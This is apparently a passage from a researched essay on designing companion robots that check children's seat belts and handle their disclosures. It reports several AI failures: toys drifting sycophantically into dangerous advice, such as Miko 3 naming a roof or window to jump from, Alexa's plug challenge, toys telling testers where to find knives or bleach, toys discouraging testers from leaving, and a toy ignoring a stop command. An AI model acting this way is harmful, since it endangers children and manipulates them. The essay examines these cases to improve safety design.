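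Children also quote people and toys. Mia might be telling a story and say, "Then the bear said, 'I took my belt off!'" If the speech recognizer misses "the bear said," it will produce an admission she never made. If it misses "Mum said" in "Mum said I'm buckled," it can produce an assurance she never gave, since she was only reporting what her mother believed at the curb.

A joke often depends on tone. "I'm climbing out the window!" sounds different with a giggle, but an ordinary transcript leaves the giggle out. A model that processes the audio directly could take the giggle into account, although children can also giggle while doing something dangerous.

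### When the robot plays along

A model that could recognize the danger may still continue the game. A language model writes replies that fit the conversation so far, and developers usually train it further to give replies that people prefer. People often like agreement, so a model can learn to agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. A companion robot's instructions may add to this by telling it to stay cheerful and keep the story going.

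Suppose the robot answers Mia's remark with "Is Teddy ready for takeoff?" and she replies, "Yes, and I'm the pilot, I'm standing up!" Her reply fits a story about flying, but she is also reporting that she is standing up in a moving car. The robot's question has made this hazard look like part of the story, and each further reply gives the robot more reason to treat her next remark as pretend.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a similar shift from harmless talk to dangerous advice. Researchers at the nonprofit tested Miko 3 and two other talking toys, Grem and Bondu, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. On an account set to age eight, a tester told Miko 3 about liking to jump, then about jumping from high things, and then about jumping from a bunk bed. When the tester asked where else to jump from, the robot suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and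 added, "Just remember, be safe."

Miko 3's last reply was dangerous, although the robot doesn't seem to have misheard anything and each of its replies suited the cheerful conversation before it. Common Sense Media found that the toys responded inconsistently to mentions of injury, fear or danger. Some suggested talking to an adult, some treated the danger as a game, and some refused to engage.

Refusing to pretend doesn't necessarily make a robot safer. When a three-year-old in the Cambridge study offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it replied, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. A robot that responded this way to the game with Teddy would spoil the game and still get no information about the belt.

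### The "guess and confirm" rule

When a robot is unsure what it heard, it has to ask, and a badly phrased question can create a new error. Wong found instructions for an unreleased ride assistant in the code of Waymo's app and published them in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. When a request is ambiguous or mumbled, the assistant is supposed to "Guess and Confirm" by putting what the rider most probably wants into a short, closed question. If a rider says only "Can you... music...", the approved reply is "It sounded like you were asking about music, is that right?"

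This works well for music. The rider knows what they asked for, has no reason to agree with a wrong guess, and loses a few seconds at most. According to the instructions, it takes less effort than repeating the request.

The same rule produces a leading question when the child is talking about a belt. Suppose the robot catches only "belt" and "now". It guesses that the belt is on, because most children are belted most of the time, and asks, "It sounded like you said your belt is on, is that right?" A child who wants to please, or who doesn't want to admit to climbing out, only has to say yes. The robot then records that the child confirmed the belt was on, when the child may have been saying it was off.

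The rule also applies only when the input is unclear. If the speech recognizer confidently transcribes "I'm not buckled" as "I'm buckled," nothing prompts the robot to ask a question.

Another part of the same instructions gives nearly the opposite advice. When a request could match several of its controls, the assistant must not guess and should offer the most likely options, such as pausing the music or skipping a track. With Mia, it would ask, "Is the belt on you or on Teddy?" That question is better because it makes the danger easy for her to mention, but it leaves out a third option, that one strap is around both of them.

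Waymo wrote these rules for an assistant that riders would start by pressing a button, not for checking seven-year-olds' seat belts. A Waymo spokesperson said that such features might never reach riders. The danger is that another company could copy a rule that makes sense for music into a machine that asks children about their safety.

### From misreading to harm

A robot that misreads a child's words can miss a hazard and leave the child in danger, or raise a false alarm and treat a safe child as unsafe. The table shows the likely results of some of the examples, assuming the robot acts on its interpretation without checking it.

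| What Mia says and means | What the robot concludes | What it does | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not buckled" | She is buckled | Thanks her and continues the story | Missed hazard: she rides unbelted and thinks the robot knows |
| "Teddy's got the belt now," and he is in her place | It is part of the game | Asks Teddy if he is comfortable | Missed hazard: the robot rewards her for leaving the belt |
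| "Teddy's got the belt now," and he is tucked in beside her | She is unbelted | Sounds an alarm and calls her mother | False alarm: a frightened child and a worried parent |
| "It's round my neck," meaning the strap | She means her scarf | Chats about the scarf | Missed hazard: the strap could strangle her |
| "I was buckled," but she has climbed out | She is still buckled | Skips the next check | Missed hazard: the mistake lasts for the rest of the ride |
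| "It's off," meaning her cardigan | The belt is off | Tells her to buckle up | False alarm: a brief annoyance, unless it keeps happening |
| "The bear said, 'I took my belt off'" | Mia took hers off | Calls her mother | False alarm: her mother may take the next call less seriously |
| Nothing, because Ben shouts "Yes!" | Mia said yes | Records her as buckled | Missed hazard: nobody has asked Mia again |

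A missed belt usually does no harm, because most rides end without a crash or hard braking, but when it does, the child may die. False alarms do a little harm much more often, and can lead to missed hazards later if Mia's mother stops answering or Mia stops mentioning Teddy.

### What has gone wrong in real products

In the best-known case, from 2021, a ten-year-old American girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, and it told her to touch a coin to a live electrical plug. Her mother stepped in, shouting "No, Alexa, no!", which Futurism later used as a title. Alexa had correctly processed the girl's request for a challenge, but it took one from a web page and failed to detect that it could kill her. Amazon said that it had fixed the error.

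Talking toys built on language models have made similar mistakes. In 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested four toys marketed for children aged 3 to 12: Curio's Grok, FoloToy's Kumma bear, the Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Some would tell a child where to find matches or knives, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

The group tested seven toys in 2026, with mixed results. Kumma, which FoloToy had temporarily taken off sale after the 2025 tests, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But a plastic bunny made by Alilo and marketed for children as young as three told testers where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. Daily Voice reported that it added, about the bags, "Let's try checking those spots." Alilo had promised a detailed review after problems in the 2025 tests.

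Results for the Miko 3 also vary by tester and date. In January, when Common Sense Media's tester asked about jumping, it suggested a roof and a window. By December, its maker had told Giella that PIRG's 2026 report named it among the toys with the most consistent safeguards, and that it beat leading general-purpose models in the company's own child-safety tests. Updates may have improved it, or PIRG's testers may not have asked about jumping.

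Common Sense Media rated 27 percent of the toys' outputs in its tests as inappropriate for children. Its testers were adults who deliberately raised risky subjects, so a child would probably hear such replies less often in ordinary play. In a poll, only 4 percent of parents whose children used these toys reported an inappropriate remark, and the organization concludes from the gap that the real rate is much higher. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of replies and the second is a share of parents. Parents don't hear everything, so the true rate could be well above what they report and still far below 27 percent.

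The individual failures are more informative than the percentage. A tester using an account set to age eight made several statements about self-harm to Bondu, which responded appropriately and flagged them for a parent. In the next exchange, Bondu gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without flagging it or connecting the question to the earlier statements. Mia's robot has to make the same sort of connection, because "Teddy's got the belt now" matters more when the only working belt in her row was hers.

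Miko 3 also mistook a tester's description of an action in a game, "Sits down next to you," for a song title. It later played a nursery rhyme that nobody had asked for and resumed it after the tester pressed stop.

Children don't always correct such mistakes. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 use three Curio toys over two sessions. The toys shut down when told "go to sleep" but not "go to bed". One boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." The children repeated themselves, spoke louder, and shook or banged the toys. When a toy kept talking over two of the boys, they stopped trying to interrupt and asked for one of the jokes it was offering.

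A child who accepts a robot's misunderstanding comes to no harm if she only wanted a joke. But if Mia says her belt is off and the robot offers her a riddle, she may take the riddle and not repeat the warning. Dangol and colleagues also saw children try to stump the toys. One boy cheered when his toy couldn't understand a deliberately confusing math question. Children could play the same game with a robot that reacts dramatically to "I'm not buckled", causing a run of false alarms.

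### Kurian's "empathy gap"

In 2024, University of Cambridge researcher Nomisha Kurian used the Alexa incident and other cases to argue that chatbots have an "empathy gap", meaning they can imitate caring conversation without understanding a child's feelings or needs. She argued that children are especially likely to treat a chatbot as a confidant who understands them, so they may not notice when it responds badly.

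More empathy would address some of these failures better than others. When a three-year-old in the Cambridge study told Gabbo "I'm sad," it replied that it was "a happy little bot" and suggested having more fun. A more empathetic toy would have responded to the child's sadness, but only if it had heard the word correctly, and Gabbo had misheard the child. The girl in the Alexa case wasn't upset, and she needed a machine that could tell a dangerous challenge from a safe one.

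"Empathy gap" therefore covers problems that need different fixes. Better microphones and training on children's voices help with mishearing, while a check on dangerous suggestions would have helped with the plug. The name could also mislead a designer into thinking a warmer robot is safer. Mia's robot could respond tenderly to everything she says about Teddy and still miss that she is out of her belt.

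Despite the gap, Kurian calls AI potentially "an incredible ally for children" when developers design it with children's needs in mind, in the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'*. She wants clear principles drawn from child development, because companies competing for the market may not develop them on their own. Kumma's improvement between 2025 and 2026 supports her view that better design can help, while Alilo's bunny shows that a company's promise to fix a problem isn't enough.

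Emily Goodacre, who worked on the Gabbo study, warns that children may tell a toy about their feelings and needs instead of an adult, and if the toy responds badly, they get no comfort from either. The same could happen with a safety problem. Once Mia has told the robot that Teddy has the belt, she may think someone will deal with it and see no reason to call her mother.

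## What the robot should do when a child may be unsafe

Once Mia has said that Teddy has the belt, her robot can do anything from asking another question to calling an ambulance. The table lists seven responses from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What it can achieve | What it costs | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question: "What's happening with the belts?" | Mia explains in her own words, which may reveal a joke | A few seconds of the story | Wastes time if the danger is immediate |
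| Request to show: "Show me your belt" | Better evidence than her word, and she may buckle up in order to show it | A few seconds, and a camera | She may unclip the belt to hold it up |
| Reminder: "Click your belt on, please" | Tells her exactly what to do | Some goodwill if she is already belted | Sounds like an accusation, and loses its effect if repeated needlessly |
| Interlock before departure | The car stays parked until the belt latches | A late start | Can keep her in a place she needs to leave |
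| Call to her mother or the operator | Brings in an adult's authority and judgment | The adult's time and attention | Frightens them both if it is a false alarm |
| Slowing or stopping | Lowers the risk of a crash at speed | Delays Mia and other traffic | Another vehicle may hit the car, or Mia may climb out |
| Emergency services | Help with an injury, a fire or a crash | Responders' time | A false call can delay help for somebody else |

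The robot escalates by moving down this list, but it needn't always start at the top. If Mia says there is smoke in the car, it should get the car stopped and call for help at once. If it is unsure whether a seat belt is on, it needs a way to decide how far to escalate.

### Weighing the danger against the response

The robot should respond when

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the child is in danger, H is the harm the response would prevent if she is, and C is the total downside of responding, including any harm the response does. H is smaller for a response that often fails. C/H is the lowest chance of danger that justifies the response.

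Suppose Mia has ten minutes left to ride, and riding without a seat belt for that time would do 1,000 points of expected harm. That figure is the chance of a crash or hard braking multiplied by how badly it would hurt her. It is illustrative, like the other values in this table.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if she is unbelted | Lowest chance that justifies it | Net gain at 7% | Net gain at 91% |
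|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken check | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | +34 | +454 |
| Call to her mother | 100 | 800 | 12.5% | −44 | +628 |
| Parking off a quiet street | 200 | 900 | 22% | −137 | +619 |
| Stopping on a fast road | 500 | 900 | 56% | −437 | +319 |

If a child says "I'm buckled" in a car with no sensor, there is roughly a 7% chance that the child isn't wearing the belt. At that probability, a spoken check prevents 35 points of harm on average and causes one. Stopping on a fast road prevents 63 points but causes 500, mostly because a driver coming up behind may not react in time.

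The stop would be worthwhile at 7 percent only if it did less than 63 points of harm, about a sixteenth of the harm of riding unbelted. That seems unlikely on a highway. The stop may also do more harm when the child really is unbelted, because she would have no belt on if another vehicle hit the stopped car.

After the sensor reads "unlatched", the chance is 91 percent, and every response in the table passes the test, including the stop on a fast road. But that stop has the smallest net gain of the four, so the robot has to compare the responses that pass instead of picking the strongest one.

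The robot should usually still ask the child first. Ten seconds is a sixtieth of the remaining ride, so waiting that long adds an expected penalty of about 15 points when the chance of danger is 91 percent. If asking gets the belt back on half the time, it saves an average of 50 points by avoiding a phone call that carries a 100-point penalty.

The robot has to weigh inconveniences, such as a spoiled story, against risks to a child's life. A rule that no inconvenience can ever outweigh such a risk would give it no guidance, because every option carries some risk. Stopping the car can kill a child, and so can driving with her properly belted. People can fairly object that somebody has to choose the thresholds. A maker could at least publish them so that parents and regulators could argue with them.

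### Before the car leaves

The best time to use an interlock and to ask to see the belt is while the car is parked in a safe place. Waiting causes little trouble then, an unworn belt does no harm, and Mia's mother may still be at the curb.

*Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Anderson, Klauer and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US road safety regulator, is the closest test of an interlock in driverless vehicles. The researchers recruited 42 adults aged 19 to 71 in Virginia, paid them $60 each and told them they were testing a ride-hailing app. Participants rode in pairs of strangers, with a researcher posing as a third passenger. Each pair took three trips of five to eight minutes on a closed track at up to 20 miles per hour, one with a human driver and two in vehicles without driving controls.

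No vehicle moved until everyone had buckled up, shut the doors and pressed a button to start. On 94 percent of trips, participants were already belted when they pressed it. If they weren't, a belt symbol flashed and a chime sounded for up to eight seconds. Those who responded to the reminder began buckling after 1.29 seconds on average and finished after 6.88 seconds.

Those two averages come from only three people, because three of the six participants who pressed the button unbelted at least once were already reaching for the belt. The times show that an adult can respond quickly to a reminder, but they are weak evidence of how quickly a seven-year-old would. The 94 percent is probably higher than it would be on ordinary rides, because participants knew they were in a study. Anderson and colleagues cite research that found belt use in ride-hailing cars as low as 26 percent.

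Some participants said they don't usually wear a belt in the back but felt they had to for the trip to begin. Interlocks are meant to have this effect. But when the United States required them for front-seat occupants in 1973, buyers hated having them in their own cars so much that Congress repealed the requirement in 1974.

Reminders may also work better than some interlocks. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Kidd and Singer that used an intermittent seat belt reminder as the baseline. A reminder that sounded indefinitely raised belt use by 34 percent, a 90-second reminder by 30 percent, and an interlock on the gearshift by only 16 percent.

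The case for an interlock is stronger for Mia than for an adult. She has no right to choose to ride unbelted, and any delay happens at the curb, while an adult can still help. With the sensor from the earlier worked example, an interlock would hold back 95 of every 100 unbelted rides and only 9 of every 900 belted ones. She may, however, learn to get around it by latching the belt behind her or around Teddy. Her mother also needs an override in case the sensor is faulty or the car has to leave a dangerous place.

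The interlock has to turn off once the car moves. Otherwise, Mia could cut the power and stop the car in the middle of a highway just by opening the buckle.

### When Mia unbuckles on the way

Anderson and colleagues assumed that passengers in driverless taxis are competent and responsible for their own safety, and assigned safety tasks on that basis. Passengers would fasten their own belts and could press a button to stop the vehicle. A dispatcher would monitor the trip, help passengers and request a stop if necessary. Mia can work a buckle and press a button, but she isn't responsible for her own safety, and a family car may have no dispatcher.

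Suppose the buckle was open for ten seconds before latching again, and Mia has just said, "Teddy's got the belt now." The robot could respond as follows, though the times are guesses that a maker would have to test with children.

1. The robot pauses the story and asks to see Mia's belt and Teddy's. The car leaves a longer gap to the vehicle in front, so that it is less likely to brake hard. This costs almost nothing even if she is joking.
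2. If she shows that she is wearing her belt properly, the story continues. If she isn't wearing it, or hasn't answered after about ten seconds, the robot gives one plain instruction: "Mia, sit down and click your belt on."
3. After another fifteen seconds or so, it repeats the instruction and calls her mother on the speaker. Parents have asked for live contact of this kind, and Mia is more likely to obey her mother than a dashboard. If her mother doesn't answer, the robot needs a second adult to try.
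4. If the belt is still off, the car heads for the nearest place where it can park away from traffic. The robot tells Mia where they are going and why.
5. Once the car has parked, the interlock works again. The robot asks Mia to stay inside, keeps her mother on the line and waits until the belt is around her.

The fourth step depends on the road. On a quiet street, the car may find a parking space within half a minute. On a highway, it should normally continue to the next exit, even though Mia will stay unbelted until then, because stopping on the shoulder could put her in greater danger. If home is closer than the exit, the car should go home.

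If Teddy really has the child's belt, the child must unlatch it before she can put it on, so the robot should not escalate as soon as the buckle sensor reads "unlatched". Otherwise it would scold her for doing what it asked. If she says she has moved the belt but the buckle never opened, the robot has good reason to doubt her.

Some hazards call for a different order of steps. If the strap is around Mia's neck, the robot may first have to tell her to unclip the belt, even though it normally tells her to buckle it. It should call an adult at the same time, and emergency services if she can't get free or has trouble breathing. An unworn belt alone doesn't justify an emergency call, because her mother can deal with it as well as an ambulance crew could.

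### Whether she will do what it says

The plan depends on Mia obeying a robot, and adults often don't obey robots. In *Robots as Hosts in Autonomous Buses*, Axelsson and colleagues (2025) put a talking robot head called Elin on a small driverless bus in Sweden. The 57 adult passengers rode in groups of two or three, once with the robot and once with only its voice. A hidden person controlled what Elin said. Elin's job was to make sure that passengers put on their seat belts, which a human operator on the bus normally did.

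In interviews afterwards, six passengers mentioned following Elin's instruction to buckle up. Others ignored it, and three said it was perhaps unnecessary because the bus was slow or because they don't usually wear belts on buses. Five wanted the robot to be more assertive. One of them suggested forcing people to buckle up, despite saying they don't follow the rule themselves.

The figure of six out of 57 counts only people who happened to mention the belt, so it isn't a compliance rate. The bus also ran at about 10 kilometers per hour, which gave passengers some excuse for not wearing one. Their comments about authority are more useful. Many doubted that Elin had any, and 19 found the human operator's presence much more comforting. But they did want a robot that could call the emergency services. Axelsson and colleagues found that people valued the robot as a source of information and a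 link to help, and Mia's robot would probably do best in the same role.

Robots in public places have had similar results. *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (Edirisinghe, 2024) tested one robot that politely admonished customers in a shop and another that managed a queue while behaving like a professional security guard. Many visitors obeyed the queue robot, but some ignored it. The shop robot failed with at least one child.

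Children are easier to influence than adults in the laboratory. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used psychologist Solomon Asch's classic test of peer pressure. A participant hears everyone else say which of three lines matches another line, then answers. The others are working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all give the same wrong answer. The right answer is easy to see, so a participant who repeats the wrong one is probably going along with the group.

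Forty-three British children aged 7 to 9 took the test, either alone or after three small humanoid robots had answered. On the rounds where the robots were wrong, children sitting with them made more mistakes than children working alone. Of those mistakes, 74 percent matched the robots' answer, compared with about 50 percent if the children had picked at random between the two wrong lines. On the other six rounds, the robots' presence made no significant difference. Adults in a parallel experiment conformed to a group of people but not to the robots.

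The 74 percent is a share of the children's mistakes, so it doesn't mean that children followed the robots three times out of four. Vollmer and colleagues also used three robots, while Mia has one. They acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots in. That would help with a belt check, because Mia's mother can give Mia's robot the same authority.

One robot may be enough to influence a child of Mia's age. *Who will you imitate?*, a study of groups of children playing with a robot, reviews earlier research in which children could choose between a person and a robot. Three-year-olds tended to trust the person, while seven-year-olds tended to trust the robot.

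A robot's influence over a child is dangerous when the robot is wrong. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 secondary school students work on a geometry problem with a robot that argued for an incorrect answer. Although all of the students had already produced evidence for the correct solution, three accepted the robot's answer immediately and eleven more gave in after a debate. The other eight held out. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that robots should signal when they are unsure.

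If Mia's robot cheerfully tells her "You're all buckled up!" because the sensor reads "latched", she may believe it even if she can see that the belt isn't across her lap. It would be less reassuring but more useful for the robot to say, "The buckle is closed, but I can't see if the belt is on you." *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* argues more generally that people should comply with a robot only as far as its abilities justify, and that designers shouldn't aim for blind obedience.

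No child in these experiments was asked to give up a game and put on a seat belt. A child gives up nothing by agreeing with a robot about the length of a line, so Mia may well be more stubborn about Teddy.

### "I'd be sad if you got hurt"

Mia may do things for a companion that she wouldn't do for a chime. *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance* (Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, 2019) describes a preliminary study in which a robot interrupted people working on a puzzle to warn them of a hazard. People seemed more likely to deal with the hazard when the robot was socially credible, though the result was only a trend. If later studies confirm it, being a good companion could make the robot a better safety monitor.

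A robot's apparent feelings can strongly influence what a child does. Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, asked 22 children aged 6 to 11 to design a necklace with a small humanoid robot. In each round, the child chose a bead and showed it to the robot, which looked happy or sad through its face, its body or both. The robot never told the child what to do. The children swapped the bead in 124 of the 132 rounds when the robot looked sad, and kept it in 117 of the 132 when it looked happy.

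Zibetti and colleagues didn't include an expressionless robot for comparison, and the children knew that they were making the necklace together. They may have taken a sad face simply as a sign that they had picked the wrong bead. Still, a robot that can change a child's choice by drooping its head has considerable power over that child.

Should Mia's robot say, "I'd be sad if you got hurt"? Parents often say such things, and people don't usually call it manipulation. The sentence directs Mia's attention to the injury rather than to any punishment, in words a seven-year-old understands. Emotional appeals may also work better than explanations. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites research in which people complied more when a robot used emotional language than when it used logical language. If the sentence gets Mia to put her belt back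 on, forbidding it may seem unreasonable.

The objection is that a parent who says this really would be sad, while the robot's maker has no good reason to believe that the robot would be. The sentence works by making a child feel responsible for a machine's feelings. A company could use the same technique to keep the child talking or sell her something, and some talking toys have already discouraged testers from leaving.

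If Mia wants to spare her robot's feelings, as the older children in Okanda's experiment seemed to, its sad voice also gives her a reason to say "I'm buckled" when she isn't. Or she may find the voice funny and take the belt off to hear it again.

One workable limit is to let the robot appeal only to feelings that somebody really has. To persuade Mia to wear her seat belt, it could say, "Your mum wants you home safe, and the belt holds you if we stop suddenly," which is warm, true and short. The limit rules out "I'd be sad" and "I won't be your friend if you don't." "Mum will be cross" may be true, but it gives Mia a reason to hide the problem. If one appeal doesn't work, the robot should call her mother instead of trying a more emotional one.

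The hard case is an emergency in which a white lie might save a child's life, because the decision rule could easily justify a small deception there. But the robot almost always has an honest alternative that is just as quick, such as "Sit down now!" The studies above don't show that pretended sadness works better, so the lie has no known advantage to offset its known drawback.

### False alarms, teasing and a calm voice

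People who hear too many false alarms stop responding to alarms, which psychologists call habituation. A false alarm therefore does more harm than it seems to. In the decision table, a call to Mia's mother prevents 800 points of harm if Mia is unbelted. If her mother has learned from needless calls to ignore half of the robot's calls, a call prevents only 400 points, and the chance of danger needed to justify it rises from 12.5 to 25 percent. The robot then has to leave some hazards unreported that would otherwise have been worth reporting.

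After interviewing shop staff, Edirisinghe made "zero erroneous admonishments" a design principle for the shop robot, along with a friendly impression and polite requests. A monitor can't follow that principle completely, because it would have to stop accusing anyone to be sure of never accusing a belted child. But it can apply the principle to accusations and still make routine requests to see the belt. Mia's robot shouldn't say "You took your belt off" until it has good evidence.

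A reminder can be persistent without being a false alarm. The reminder in Kidd and Singer's experiment was indefinite, but people could easily end the noise by putting on the belt. A reminder that continues after Mia has buckled up teaches her that buckling makes no difference. One that stops when the belt latches around Teddy is worse, because it teaches her that she can end the reminder without wearing the belt. The robot should therefore ask to see the belt before it stops reminding her.

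Children may also provoke a robot on purpose. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* describes earlier work by Brščić and colleagues in which children abused a security robot. The robot couldn't talk them out of it, but keeping it away from them worked. A robot on Mia's dashboard can't leave, so it has to make teasing dull. If it always answers "I'm not buckled!" with the same short request to show the belt, without sounding a siren or acting hurt, she should tire of the joke. The story should start again only when she is belted, so that it rewards her for wearing the belt.

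The robot should keep checking however often she teases. Even if 99 of every 100 admissions are jokes, the 1 percent chance that one is real is five times the 0.2 percent that justifies a spoken check in the table. That chance is too low to justify calling her mother every time, which would require at least one admission in eight to be real.

A calm voice helps with all of this, as long as it isn't cheerful. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites another study in which people complied more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. Mia's robot could reserve a slower, plainer voice for real safety instructions, begin with her name and give one instruction at a time. She can then learn to tell a request to put on her belt from a story about one.

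A child's calm also depends on knowing what is happening. Sixteen of the Swedish bus passengers said they felt safer because Elin told them what was going on, such as when the bus stopped for a car that had come too close. A child alone in a car that suddenly leaves its route has more reason to be frightened than they did, and a frightened child may try to get out. The robot could say, "We're going to park so you can put your belt on, and Mum's on the phone," so that the child knows what is happening, what to do and who is with her.

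## When the robot should tell an adult what a child said

Mia loses no privacy when her robot tells her mother that a seat belt is off, especially if the robot warned her before the ride that it would. But children also tell companions things they wouldn't say in front of the family. A disclosure is something private a child tells the robot that may call for an adult's help. The robot has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether help is needed.

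Suppose that Mia says one of these things on three different rides, and adds "Don't tell Mum" each time:

- "I swallowed the little round battery."
- "Uncle Rob comes in my room and I'm not allowed to say."
- "I broke the blue mug and hid it behind the fridge."

The battery is an immediate physical danger, the remark about Uncle Rob may be a sign of abuse, and the mug is an ordinary secret.

### Who needs to know

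If a child says she has swallowed a button battery, the robot should immediately call her mother and the emergency services, and tell her that it is doing so, because the battery can cause severe burns in her gullet within two hours. If the adult it would normally call is the danger, the robot should not contact that adult. For example, if a child at home says "Daddy's got a knife and Mummy's crying", the robot should call the police, because an alert on her father's phone could make things worse.

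Possible abuse is harder to handle because one sentence from a child rarely makes it clear. A secret between Mia and her Uncle Rob could be that he is molesting her, or that he has hidden her mother's birthday present in her room. Her mother might be the best person to find out which, or she might already know about the abuse and have told Mia to keep quiet. Parents are the obvious people to alert, but a parent may be the abuser. In the US Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2022*, about three quarters of the perpetrators were a parent of the victim.

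The robot should therefore send a possible sign of abuse to a trained person outside the household, who can decide whether to contact the child protection authorities. Nothing about it should appear in the family's app, where the abuser might read it. Even then, an abusive father might be able to ask for the recording in which his daughter described what he did, because US privacy rules give parents of children under 13 a right to review the personal information that an online service has collected from their child.

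The robot can ask Mia one open question, tell her that she did nothing wrong by speaking up, and say that it will get help from someone whose job is to keep children safe. It shouldn't investigate, because leading questions can change a child's account, which may later become evidence.

When a child talks about self-harm, a parent usually needs to know, and needs advice on what to do next. But if the child says the reason is something at home, the trained reviewer should again decide whom to tell. A seven-year-old who says "I wish I was dead" after losing a game may mean very little by it, but the robot can't determine that from the words alone.

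The robot doesn't need to tell an adult about the mug. It could encourage Mia to own up, but if it reports her, she learns that it passes on everything. Some secrets are more serious than the mug but less serious than the one about Uncle Rob. For example, it is ordinary for a child to say "Nobody plays with me" once, but it is a reason for concern if she says it every day for a month.

When an adult needs to know what a child said, the robot can first encourage the child to tell the adult herself, or offer to call the adult so they can talk about it together. If she refuses, the robot can tell her what it will pass on and to whom. It should keep the report from her only if her knowing about it would put someone in danger.

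### Whether children confide in robots

This matters only if children tell robots such things, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Secret-Sharing* (2011), the roboticist Cindy Bethel and her colleagues found that preschoolers aged 4 to 6 were about as likely to share a secret with a humanoid robot as with an adult, and needed a similar amount of prompting. The study was small, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

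Bethel's group later had either a robot or a person interview 60 children aged 8 to 12 about bullying. *Using Robots to Interview Children about Bullying* (2016) reports that children were more likely to tell the robot than the person that fellow students got teased about their looks. The interview covered many questions, so this difference could be due to chance. The children were also describing what happened to their classmates, which is easier than describing what happened to themselves.

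A University of Cambridge study came closer to personal disclosure. In *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?*, Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues (2022) gave 28 children aged 8 to 13 a 45-minute session with Nao, the small humanoid robot that Okanda also used. Nao asked about happy and sad memories and went through standard questionnaires on mood and anxiety. The children and their parents had already filled in questionnaires online.

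The session with the Nao robot picked up possible problems more often than either the children's or the parents' online answers did. Children who seemed to be struggling answered more negatively with the robot, while those who seemed well answered more positively. Some children confided things to the robot that they hadn't shared before. But no person asked the same questions in the same room, so a kind stranger might have learned just as much. The parents also watched from next door, and a child alone with a robot might say more.

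About half of the 39 children in the interview study trusted a robot to keep things private, so it is reasonable to plan for a child reporting abuse to a robot at home, although none of the three studies shows that this will happen.

### What families want a robot to pass on

Parents don't always want a robot to tell them what their child said. In *Our business, not the robot's* (2024), Levinson, McKinney and colleagues describe workshops at a museum in Bloomington, Indiana, where families met Haru, a tabletop robot from Honda's research institute. Each child and parent separately marked in a booklet whether they would accept Haru doing various things in a home. They then filled in the same booklet together and had to agree on their answers.

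Eight families took part, and the analysis covers six. Children said yes more often than their parents. Before they talked, parent and child agreed on about half of the questions on average. The answers they then gave together were much closer to the parents' original answers.

One question was whether Haru could tell a girl's parents, if they asked, that she had eaten an extra cookie. In one family, the daughter said yes but her mother said no: "A robot doesn't need to tattle on you." The mother wanted to hear the truth from her daughter, and she doubted that the robot's version would be right. A mother in another family didn't want a "tattle tale" either. No family would let Haru tell a toy company that a child wanted a purple toy car.

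Six families who chose to spend part of a museum visit on robots can't represent families in general. Taking a cookie is also a minor offense, about as serious as breaking a mug, and a mother who doesn't want to be told about it would almost certainly want to know if her child had swallowed a battery. The study is more useful for the parents' reason, that owning up is the child's job, because a robot that reports every small offense takes that job away from the child.

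Parents of older children want to hear more when the subject is serious. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yu, Cao and colleagues showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology extracts from real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. The parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a single flirtatious remark as high risk. They wanted notifications about subjects such as sex, drugs and bullying, summaries of risky conversations, and advice on how to talk to their child about them. The experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm. They preferred to involve adults only in a crisis and to have the companion respond to everything else with gentle refusals and prompts to reflect.

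The parents had children aged 13 to 21, so their answers may not apply to a seven-year-old. The researchers also didn't ask young people which alerts they would accept. But Yu and colleagues cite research in which 76 percent of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star. Angry users are the most likely to write reviews, so the share of children who are unhappy is probably lower.

The experts' approach is more cautious about alerting adults, but it requires the robot to store more of what a child says. A robot can respond to a single alarming sentence and then delete it. To detect that a child has been lonely for a month, it has to keep a month of what she said.

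### Mandated reporters

If Mia said the sentence about Uncle Rob to her teacher, the law would largely determine what happened next. Every US state requires people in certain jobs to report suspected child abuse to a child protection agency or the police. These mandated reporters typically include teachers, doctors, nurses, social workers and child care workers. They need a reasonable suspicion rather than proof. The law generally protects them if they report in good faith, and can punish them if they knowingly fail to report. Some states, including Texas and New Jersey, extend the duty to everyone.

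A robot isn't a mandated reporter, because these laws apply to people. It holds no job or license, and a court can't fine it for staying silent. But an employee of the operator in Texas who reads Mia's remark on a screen may have reason for suspicion, and could well have to report it. A duty to report can also apply to people who never meet the child. California's list of mandated reporters, for example, includes people who process photographs for a living.

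Under a similar federal rule, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. A legislature could apply the same approach to robots by requiring operators to act on what their staff learn, without requiring them to examine every conversation.

The argument that a robot should behave like a mandated reporter is that a child shouldn't get less protection because she confided in a robot instead of a teacher. Mia may tell the robot because it is easier than telling her teacher, and she is unlikely to know about any difference in what each is required to do. By selling the robot as a companion, the company also encouraged her to confide in it, which strengthens the case that the company owes her a duty of care.

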